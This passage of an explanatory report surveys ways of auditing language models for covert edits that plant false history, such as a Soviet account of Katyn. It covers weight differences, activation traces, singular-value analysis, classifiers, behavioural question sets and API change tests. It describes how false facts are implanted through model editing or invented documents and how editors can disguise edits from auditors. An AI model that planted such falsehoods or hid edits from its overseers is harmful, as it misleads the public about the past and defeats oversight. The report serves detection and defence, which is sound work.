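The simplest check needs only a hash of the original, which is a short string computed from the entire file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare it with the one the developer published. A digital signature also proves who released the file. The developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

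Both checks catch a doctored copy passed off as the original, but neither is evidence that the original is accurate. If a ministry edited its own model's account of Katyn and then signed the file, the file would pass both. The Burdenko report was authentic in the same sense, since its commission members did sign it. A mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering either, because people often republish models in compressed form, which also changes the file.

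### Subtracting one model from the other

An auditor with both models can subtract each matrix of the reference model from the matching matrix of the suspect one:

D = W(suspect) − W(reference)

For each weight matrix, D is the difference between the original model and the edited one, so it is zero if the matrix hasn't changed. ROME changes only one matrix, and because the update has rank one, all the rows of that matrix's D are multiples of a single row. MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave a similar low-rank change in about five matrices.

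*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the rank of D normally equals the number of facts in a batch, so the auditor can count the edits. The count is less reliable when edits share a subject. For example, edits to the perpetrator and date of the Katyn massacre have nearly the same key, so they would look almost like one edit.

They also worked out how to recover the edited subject. Their concern was privacy, because a company that edits a model to remove someone's phone number may reveal it to anyone who compares the two versions. The same mathematics helps an auditor. For a ROME edit,

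D = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying D by C on the right cancels the inverse, because C is symmetric:

DC = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of DC is a multiple of k, the key for the edited subject. The auditor can now run names such as "Katyn massacre" and "bombing of Guernica" through the reference model, record the key that each produces, and look for one that points the same way as those rows. After a batch of edits, the rows of DC are mixtures of several keys. The auditor then scores each candidate key q by how much of it such mixtures can reproduce:

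ρ = ‖Vᵀq‖ / ‖q‖

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the mixtures, so ρ is 1 for a key in their span and 0 for a key perpendicular to all of them.

Sun and colleagues tested this on batches of 10 to 100 edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit in three models with six to eight billion weights. They recovered 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. The auditor doesn't need the editor's exact C, since an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well for MEMIT as one from 100,000. Using only the two models' output probabilities, the team recovered 43% to 96% of the subjects in batches of 100.

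To find the relation, they looked for the sentence about which the model had become much more certain. Let H be the entropy of the next token, a measure of how unsure the model is. The score for each candidate wording is

(H before − H after) / H after

For CounterFact edits made with MEMIT, the method ranked the true wording first in 35% to 57% of cases and in the top 20 in at least 94%. Its mistakes were often close to the true wording. For an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, for example, it also gave high scores to other sentences about places, such as where something "was developed".

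The method works only if the auditor's list of candidates includes the right subject, so it makes sense to draw the list from facts that states have rewritten before. Sun and colleagues also found that an editor can disguise the subject's key, although a heavy disguise damages the model. The disguise hides which subject was edited, but an auditor can still detect the edit because D is still zero in nearly every matrix and has low rank in the rest.

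### Edits inside an ordinary update

Developers rarely release a new version of a model with only a few matrices changed. Ordinary fine-tuning usually adjusts all of them, in which case

D = U + E

where U is the ordinary update and E is the edit. The auditor sees only the sum. E may stand out if it is much stronger in its own direction than anything in U, but a weaker edit would be lost. Low rank is no longer a clear sign of an edit either, because LoRA fine-tuning also produces low-rank updates. If the developer trained the new version from scratch, subtraction is useless, because the weights of the two models no longer correspond.

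Several researchers have therefore tried to work out what an update taught the model, whatever form the change takes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest directions in D and measures how closely the model's activations align with them on a given input. If questions about Katyn aligned with one of these directions and questions about other massacres did not, an auditor would have reason to look more closely.

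*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) attempts the more ambitious task of answering any plain-language question about how two models differ. An auditor could then ask which historical facts an update had changed. But the tests mostly cover simple updates that one answer can describe fully, and finding one false fact in a general update is much harder.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to every possible next token on ordinary text, then collects the tokens the newer model scores higher than the older one does. It identified what a model had been trained to do even when the relevant examples were hidden among normal-looking data, including in harder cases where an earlier method failed.

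### Traces in the activations

The most thorough test on implanted false facts comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and altered models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the hidden states in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged

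δ = h(altered) − h(original)

over all the samples. The text had nothing to do with the implanted facts, so one might expect the average to contain nothing about them. In fact it revealed the subject of the training.

They interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activations during a simple word-repetition task and checked which tokens the model then predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of training. Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the altered model's activations while it generated text. When they did this with a model trained on false claims about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

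The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the training was for. The agent could ask both models up to five questions. They tested it on 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights, 20 of which had false facts implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning. A second agent could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activation results.

| Agent | Identified the broad subject | Named specific details |
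|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The paper's claim that the agent is over 30 times better at identifying details comes from comparing 30% with 1%. That is a large improvement, but the agent still missed the details in most models. In a model trained on a false history of Katyn, it might discover that the training concerned a wartime massacre near Smolensk without identifying the culprit in the false version. An auditor would still know what to ask about.

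The method also works when the difference between the two models includes some ordinary training. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues used a reference version from before the model was trained as a chat assistant. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent did about equally well. However, the false-fact training came last in these tests, so no later training could have weakened the trace. Chat training by itself left little or no trace, which suggests that the method would not often mistake a broad, legitimate update for a suspicious one. Legitimate training on a narrower subject did leave a partial trace.

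Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every invented document is about the same subject, so the model can predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. When they replaced this part of the altered model's activations with the original model's, the altered model became worse at predicting the invented documents. Two of the three models they tested also became better at predicting ordinary text.

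Consistent with this explanation, mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the trace, although in one small model it also weakened the false beliefs. This is the method's main weakness. Slocum and colleagues' procedure already includes ordinary text, so the method may find little in models trained that way.

None of the 33 models had a localized edit. Such an edit would probably leave a fainter trace on unrelated text, because editors try to preserve locality.

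### Without a reference model

An auditor who has only the suspect weights can't calculate D, but a strong edit may still stand out within the matrix itself. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for it with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are column vectors of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. These v's are unrelated to the value v in a ROME edit. The singular values σ give the strength of each piece and are ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit adds one strong rank-one piece to the matrix, so it may appear among the first few terms.

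A matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 2 and 1. If an edit adds 9 to the 1, the singular values become 10 and 2, and the component with the largest singular value consists mostly of the edit. Removing that component removes both the edit and the original 1. If the edit adds only 0.5, the singular values are 2 and 1.5, and removing the component with the largest one would destroy ordinary knowledge and leave the edit in place.

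In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine 0.98). In Llama 3 8B the cosine was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the strongest pieces. Youssef and colleagues therefore removed the k strongest pieces, trying each k up to 15 for ROME, and checked whether the model then predicted the same next token as the original model.

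EditScope is a separate tool for identifying the planted object, such as "German army". To build it, the researchers put 600 edited matrices with known planted objects into the model one at a time and trained other weights in the model until it produced the right object for each matrix. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model could get the answer only from the edited matrix. With a suspect matrix in place, the trained model should produce the object that the forger planted.

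The table shows EditScope's accuracy and the best result from removing pieces, all for one edit at a time.

| Editing method | Model | Planted object identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
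| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

For edits made with ROME or a close variant, EditScope identified the object in 88% to 99% of cases. It did nearly as well on types of relation that were not in its training data, where its lowest score was 85%. It also identified over 99% of the objects inserted with MEND.

AlphaEdit is the important exception. Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's success with other methods to the unnaturally high probability those methods give the new object, which AlphaEdit avoids. AlphaEdit's edits are also much less concentrated in the strongest pieces. Restoring 64% of the original answers in Llama 3 8B required removing 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

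Removing an edit was easier than recovering the original answer. With 13 pieces removed, Qwen2.5 gave the planted answer in 26% of cases and the original one in 63%, so in some cases it gave neither. In one GPT-2 XL example, an edit changed the location of National Highway 45 from Georgia to Venezuela, and the repaired model answered Mexico. An auditor who repaired a Katyn edit should therefore not assume that the model's new answer is its original one. The reported figures also use the best k for each model, which an auditor without the original model could not choose by comparison.

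EditScope has a similar practical problem, because its training examples came from editing clean copies of the same model. An auditor without a clean copy would have to make the examples by editing the suspect model, so every example would also contain the suspected edit.

An auditor who knows only the planted object knows little about which fact was changed, because an object such as "German" could be the answer to thousands of questions. Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the relation from the edited matrix. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 3% for guessing. An audit for state revision might need to distinguish only a few relations, such as "carried out by" and "built by". With five relations, the classifier's accuracy for Llama 3 was 79%.

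### Has anyone edited this model at all?

EditScope gives an answer for any matrix, edited or not, so the auditor first needs a reason to suspect an edit. Youssef and colleagues found two possible signs. One is that the rows of the matrix become far more similar to one another, because ROME shifts most of them in the same direction in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In some of their GPT-2 XL tests, average similarity rose more than 175-fold. The edited layer then stands out clearly from the other layers, so the auditor doesn't need a reference model. But in Llama 3, the edit shifts about half the rows in one direction and half in the opposite direction, and the similarity hardly changes.

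The other sign does appear in Llama 3, but more weakly than in GPT-J. The researchers removed between zero and 15 pieces from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same Wikipedia excerpt. With GPT-J, the average was 1.37 for unedited matrices and 2.46 for edited ones. With Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84, a difference that may be too small to show whether a single model has been edited.

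Ordinary capability tests are no substitute, because planted falsehoods barely changed the scores in Mao and colleagues' tests.

### Checking a list of suspect facts

An auditor with a list of suspect facts can ask the model about them and compare its answers with the documents. Access to the model's internal activity helps the auditor determine whether a false answer, such as the Soviet version of Katyn, came from an edit or from the model's training text.

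*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, the classifier received the model's final hidden state on a reworded question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It combined many simple yes-or-no rules about these numbers to label the fact. Training used only 126 facts, half of them edited. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of "edited" labels that are correct with the share of edits found, for GPT-J. On an unedited model, the score was 46% to 48%.

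| Editing method | ZsRE facts | CounterFact facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% |

ROME edits are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. The meta-learning methods MEND and MALMEN cause subtler changes. MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, which makes the edited ones harder to pick out.

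A classifier trained on one model worked about as well on a fine-tuned version of the same model, so an auditor can train a classifier on an openly available original and use it to examine a version that someone else has altered. Results were less consistent when the set of facts also changed. Classifiers trained on ZsRE still scored about 90% on CounterFact edits made with ROME, but on those made with MALMEN they scored 26% for GPT-J and 7% for GPT-2 XL.

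In May 2026 Mao and colleagues published similar tests on GPT-2 XL. Their classifiers were highly accurate on ROME and MEMIT edits. They could also detect false facts placed in the prompt from output probabilities alone, which might help expose a hidden instruction. But each classifier needed training on a particular editing method and did poorly on others, which is a problem because investigators are unlikely to know which method a forger used.

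False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose an auditor checks 200 historical facts, one of them edited, with a classifier that detects 90% of edited facts and wrongly flags 9% of the others, which is roughly the performance achieved on ROME's CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The classifier will probably flag the edit along with about 18 unedited facts. Running it only on answers that contradict the documents would remove most of these false alarms. High confidence may also be a weaker sign of editing in current models, which often assign a probability near 1 to well-known facts that nobody has edited.

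### Removing only the false facts

Removing the strongest pieces of a matrix erases accurate corrections as well as planted falsehoods. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to remove chosen edits and keep the rest. They attached a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the strongest u's and v's. A gate near 1 leaves its entry almost unchanged, and lower values shrink it more. They then adjusted the gates until the model's answers about the chosen facts resembled those of a version with the strongest pieces removed entirely. They also penalized changes at any token other than the last one in the subject's name.

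They made 100 CounterFact edits to each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's next token after this attempt matched the original model's on those 50 facts and the edited model's on the other 50.

| Editing method | Reversed facts, before | Reversed facts, after | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | 26% | 50% | 57% |

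Repairing 50 of the MEMIT edits disturbed nearly half of the edits that were meant to stay. Using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back was simpler and preserved the other edits better on CounterFact, though it usually did worse on ZsRE. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the auditor already knows which facts were edited, so errors in detection carry over into the repair.

Holmov and colleagues' mask also reverses ROME and MEMIT edits without the original weights, by zeroing the same positions for every edit. Like the removal of pieces, it undoes corrections as well as lies. Mao and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights are hard to undo without the original model. That conclusion is too pessimistic for ROME but fairly accurate for AlphaEdit.

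### Where the tests stop

The largest model given a localized edit in these detection studies has eight billion weights, and the edit classifiers were tested only on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. EditScope's results come from models with one edited fact each, but inserting the Soviet version of Katyn would require changing at least three. Reversal works on batches of edits, but less well for MEMIT. After 1,000 edits, removing pieces restored between 47% and 67% of the original answers, depending on the model.

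Almost every method also requires knowing how the forger made the edit. EditScope and the classifiers learn from examples of a particular editing method, and Sun and colleagues' calculation assumes the edit used one of three known formulas. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves out facts changed by ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can now compete with specialized editing methods, and it need not produce one dominant component in any weight matrix.

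The hardest case is a large model that a ministry trained itself, with a false history implanted through invented documents and no published earlier version. An auditor has no earlier weights to subtract from the current ones. Training on the documents also spreads the changes across many layers, and nobody has tested EditScope or the removal of strong pieces on changes that widespread. Truth probes are the main remaining tool, and they can miss plausible falsehoods. Having the weights may therefore give an auditor little advantage over someone who can only ask the model questions.

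## Finding an edit by questioning the model

A behavioural audit needs only the model's answers, so a newspaper or a history department could run one on a commercial chatbot. There is little direct evidence of how well this works. *Has this Fact been Edited?* left detection from answers alone to future work. In Minder and colleagues' tests, an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations named specific details of the hidden training only 1% of the time, presumably mainly because it didn't know what to ask about.

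### Where to look

Suppose a model stores a million facts about the past and someone has edited one of them. An auditor picks facts at random and asks 10,000 questions. Even if the edited fact always produces the false answer and the auditor always recognizes it, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

For an even chance, the auditor would need about 693,000 questions.

An auditor is far more likely to find the edit by working from a list of likely targets. Suppose the auditor lists 500 events of the kinds that governments have rewritten before, and there is a 60% chance that the list includes the edited event. Under the same generous assumptions, asking one question about each event has a 60% chance of finding the edit.

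The edit won't appear in every answer, though. In free-answer tests on Llama 3 8B, ROME's edits showed in 57% of rewordings. If each wording is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of five reveals the edit is

1 − 0.43⁵ ≈ 98.5%

Asking about each event in five wordings takes 2,500 questions and gives an overall chance of success of 0.6 × 0.985, or about 59%. With one wording per event, the chance is 34%.

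The 57% comes from an experiment, but the million facts and the 60% are guesses. Treating the wordings as independent is also probably too optimistic, because some edits show up in most wordings and others in few. If half of all edits showed up in 90% of wordings and the other half in 24%, the average would still be 57%, but five wordings would catch only 87% of edits.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the model has not been edited. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance of an edit, finding nothing in all 2,500 answers would lower that to about 4%. Most of that 4% is the chance of an edit to an event that was not on the list.

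### What unedited models get wrong

HistoricalMisinfo, a test set that Ortu and colleagues published in 2026, is the closest thing to a ready-made list. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each in eleven formats, for a total of 5,500 prompts. The five models tested gave non-factual answers to between 10.6% (Grok 3 mini) and 31.6% (Mistral 7B) of the neutral prompts. When prompts asked for the revisionist version, the share was above 80% for every model, so an auditor has to avoid hinting at the false account in the questions.

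Nothing suggests that anyone had edited these five models, yet even the best of them had about 584 of its 5,500 answers flagged (10.6%). When prompted for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model generated text about a dam breach that never happened instead of the explosion of the nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym. An auditor who treated every such answer as a sign of tampering would be overwhelmed.

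Asking each question in several wordings makes this worse if a single bad answer raises an alarm. The table uses a hypothetical set of 500 events, one of them edited, and five independent wordings of each question. Questions about the edited event get a bad answer 57% of the time, and questions about the other events 10.6% of the time.

| Bad answers needed to flag an event | Chance of flagging the edited event | Unedited events flagged |
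|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 98.5% | about 214 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 89% | about 45 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 63% | about 5 |

The last rule is practical, since a historian could check half a dozen events in a day, but it can also flag unedited events because ordinary errors cluster on particular events. Across the five models, 38.4% of answers about Guinea were non-factual. At that rate, about 15 of the 50 Guinean events in the set would fail the three-out-of-five rule without any edit.

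A better way to cut false alarms is to look for a particular falsehood. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the flagged answers stated the revisionist account as fact, or about five of GPT-4.1 mini's 5,500 answers and 73 of Mistral 7B's 5,500. Most of the other flagged answers left out facts or gave false balance. An auditor who counts only answers that blame the German army for Katyn will therefore have few false alarms, but will miss an edit that makes the model vague about who was responsible.

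The format of the question also affects the baseline. Social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. An auditor can learn little from a suspect model's museum labels without comparing them to other models' labels about the same events.

### Who decides that an answer is false

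No historian can read thousands of answers for every model, so Ortu and colleagues used three other language models as judges and took the majority classification. The measured error rate depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-4.1 mini, one judge classified 8.3% of the answers as non-factual and another 28.2%, while the majority figure was 11.5%. The judges agreed more on which models did best and worst, which suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than any single rate.

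To check the judges, five people rated 30 of the responses, and the judges' majority matched the human majority 86.2% of the time. The human raters agreed with one another less well. The match is encouraging, but 30 responses are too few to show how the judges perform on any one country or type of event.

An auditor also has to keep the same judge throughout. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of several models as essay markers, and all five version changes altered how strictly the model marked. If an auditor's judge became stricter between March and September, an unchanged chatbot would appear to have got worse at history. During the study, a provider withdrew one of the models from accounts like the researchers'. An auditor can avoid both problems by using a judge with open weights, saved on their own computer.

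The reference accounts are a separate source of error. No professional historians helped compile HistoricalMisinfo, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of events and sources reflects their own knowledge and languages. Seven countries supply 84.2% of the entries: China (100 events), Russia and the Soviet Union (76), Germany (75), Japan and Guinea (50 each), North Korea (40) and the Philippines (30). Poland has three, the United States two and Turkey none. The 60% chance in the search calculation might be about right for an edit that favoured the Russian or Chinese government, but a search using this list could not find one that changed a model's answer about who was responsible for the Armenian genocide.

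The wording of the prompts could also hide an edit. A language model wrote them from a summary of the factual account, so some may reveal part of the true answer, and edited models often revert to the true answer when a prompt mentions it. Other prompts, like the one about the accident of 1957, never name the event, so a localized edit tied to the event's name may not affect the responses. Anyone adapting the set for an audit should add short questions that name the event but not the culprit.

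### Other makers and other languages

If one developer's model answers that the German army carried out the Katyn massacre and models from five other developers answer that the NKVD did, the first model is worth investigating. A forger would need access to all six sets of weights to make them all give the false answer. The comparison can still mislead. Models trained on the same web pages can share a false answer that nobody planted, and a model trained mostly on Russian text could differ from the others without having been edited.

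Asking in several languages raises the same difficulty. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. They first asked each yes-or-no question four times in identical words. All four answers agreed in only 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. An auditor who asked once in each language could easily mistake this randomness for a real difference between languages.

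Some of the differences between languages were much too large for that. Russian answers scored 0.15 out of 1 for agreement with the overall consensus on whether Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable". Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania was mostly Romanian in 1918. But in all four languages the models were in near agreement that the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. Cocu and colleagues attribute the gaps to the text available in each language. Their results are another reason to begin with facts that documents settle, because a disagreement between languages about one of those is harder to explain without an edit.

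A localized edit might itself cause such a disagreement. The Polish name for the Katyn massacre probably gives the edited layer a different key than the English name does, so an edit made in English could leave the model's answer in Polish correct.

### Earlier versions

Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes much of the baseline, since an old mistake will usually appear in both. But the auditor needs answers from before the edit and may not be able to get them afterwards. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, which lets other programs send questions to a hosted model. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one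 it evaluated, and none of those that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot uses.

An auditor should therefore save dated answers regularly, before anyone suspects an edit. Even this may cause legal trouble, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

Answers often change even when the model hasn't. A server processes users' questions in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measured this effect by rerunning the same two models with a different batch size.

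| Type of answer | Changed with no update |
|---|---|
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% |
| Chat reply, judged by its substance | 11.4–21.4% |

Across six models, between 0.4% and 1.2% of multiple-choice answers changed by chance. On a list of 500 events, an auditor should therefore expect two to six multiple-choice answers to change, compared with around 25 short answers.

Honest updates change many more answers than an edit does. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions or on a new answering policy, the models gave substantively different answers to 31–61% of short factual questions on other subjects, though their accuracy changed by no more than about five points. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to find an edit. It is better to look for changes in one direction, from the documented answer to a falsehood that some government has promoted.

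Usama and Qadir propose that, before training an update, the developer write down which questions it should answer differently and publish a hash of that description, so that nobody can alter it later unnoticed. An auditor then puts ordinary questions from outside that scope to the model from before and after the update, and counts the answers that differ. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, and a few hundred to a few thousand questions are often enough to establish that fewer than 5% of answers outside the scope have changed.

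Such a certificate would do little to rule out an edit to a model's account of a massacre. Edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed 2.4% to 3.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's multiple-choice answers outside the declared scope, so they passed the 5% test. On Llama 3.1 8B, they changed 7.7% to 18.2%. Training Qwen on false facts changed only 5.3% of its answers overall, but about 90% of those closely related to the facts. An audit of historical answers would need a separate limit for each sensitive subject, including the Katyn massacre.

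### Has the served model changed at all?

Statistical tests can establish that a hosted model has changed without asking it anything about history. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as an API and a trusted copy of the model, or one API in two different months. They then calculate

d = m(A, A) + m(B, B) − 2m(A, B)

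Here m is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If A and B come from the same model, answers match as often between the samples as within them, and d is close to zero. A permutation test shuffles the answers between the two samples many times to show how large d could be by chance.

The test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code when the prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models served versions that differed from the weights Meta had released.

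Newer tests are much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. By averaging these over repeated requests, they could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. They monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method works only on services that disclose log probabilities. Of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23% did.

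*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer, so the model alternates unpredictably between them even on its least random setting. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. Three identical answers to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model would produce them a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). With five prompts, the chance that an unchanged model gives three identical answers to every one is (¼)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Over 23 days, the method identified lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the host had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

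None of these studies tried a localized edit. ROME is designed to leave unrelated prompts almost untouched, so its effect on "x" might be too small to detect. Training on invented documents should be easier to detect. It usually uses LoRA, which changes the weights much less per step than ordinary fine-tuning does. But in one small model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step, and training on 40,000 documents takes many more than 256 steps.

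The greater limitation is that these tests detect a change but don't show what changed. New hardware, compression and safety updates all trigger them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, likewise compare a service with an authentic copy that the auditor runs, and their test responds to hidden prompts as well as altered weights. An auditor can sensibly use such a test to decide when to repeat the historical questions and compare the new answers with the saved ones.

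### What outside bodies have checked

Several organizations audited chatbots' answers in 2026, looking for misinformation in general rather than edits. In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it published corrections.

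Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* has the design closest to what a search for edits would need. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, partly on whether a model gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. None of the models repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic questions, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. If the questions included Katyn, a daily record like this would show when a chatbot changed its account of it.

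Many chatbots search the web before answering, which can hide an edit, so good results in such audits are weak evidence that a model's weights are unedited. Where the service allows it, an auditor should ask each question with web search both on and off.

### From a false answer to its cause

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot repeatedly blames the German army for Katyn. Follow-up questions about the date, the Politburo's order and Moscow's admission in 1990 can help narrow down the cause. Earlier experiments would lead us to expect the patterns below, but each has another explanation, which may be innocent.

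| Cause | Likely pattern | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Localized edit | Blames the German army, but still dates the killings to spring 1940 and describes the Politburo's order | Training text that mixes both accounts |
| Training on invented documents | Tells a consistent story set in autumn 1941 | Training text drawn largely from Soviet sources |
| Suppression | Refuses or stays vague about the whole subject, but gives the facts under other prompts | General caution about atrocities, or an edit that left the truth recoverable |
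| Hidden instruction | Changes suddenly, and may differ between the chatbot and the API | A new version of the model |
| Ordinary error | Varies from one wording or attempt to the next | An edit that works only for some wordings |

The contradictions in the first row are the most useful sign of a localized edit, but unedited models contradict themselves too. The auditor should ask other models the same follow-up questions and count how often their answers conflict.

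Timing can strengthen the case considerably. If the chatbot named the NKVD until one Monday and the German army from the Tuesday, while a change test detected a difference overnight and rival models stayed the same, ordinary error and old training data would be poor explanations. Somebody probably intervened, though not necessarily by changing the weights. In 2025 the version of Grok on X ran on altered system prompts on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

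A user cannot see such a prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) tries to detect false facts inserted in a prompt from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, but many services don't disclose those probabilities. The auditor would still need the weights, the developer's records or an admission to establish that an edit caused the false answer.

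## Whether edited models could change what the public believes about the past

An edited account of Katyn changes public belief only if people ask a model about the massacre, accept its answer and don't learn the true account elsewhere. The argument for concern has four premises:

1. People get historical answers from models, and the answers influence them.
2. Someone with a motive can alter the weights of a model that people use.
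3. Other sources will not correct the false answer.
4. Editing gives a forger something that cheaper methods do not.

If one of these is false for a particular actor, that actor is unlikely to rewrite much history by editing a model.

### Do historical answers from models change minds?

OpenAI reports about 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, though according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. Nobody seems to have published how many of them ask about history, but there are better figures for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its survey markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Among people who used chatbots, 44% trusted the news they got from them,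 compared with 17% of people who didn't use them.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 1,912 Americans read accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, while others read one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with either its default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative one. All the AI accounts kept to the facts. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

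| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that about 61% of people who read the liberal version ended up more liberal than the average Wikipedia reader, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

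These shifts are small, and the default version had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Karell thinks the effects could compound in people who use chatbots often, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but the experiment measured opinions only once, right after the reading.

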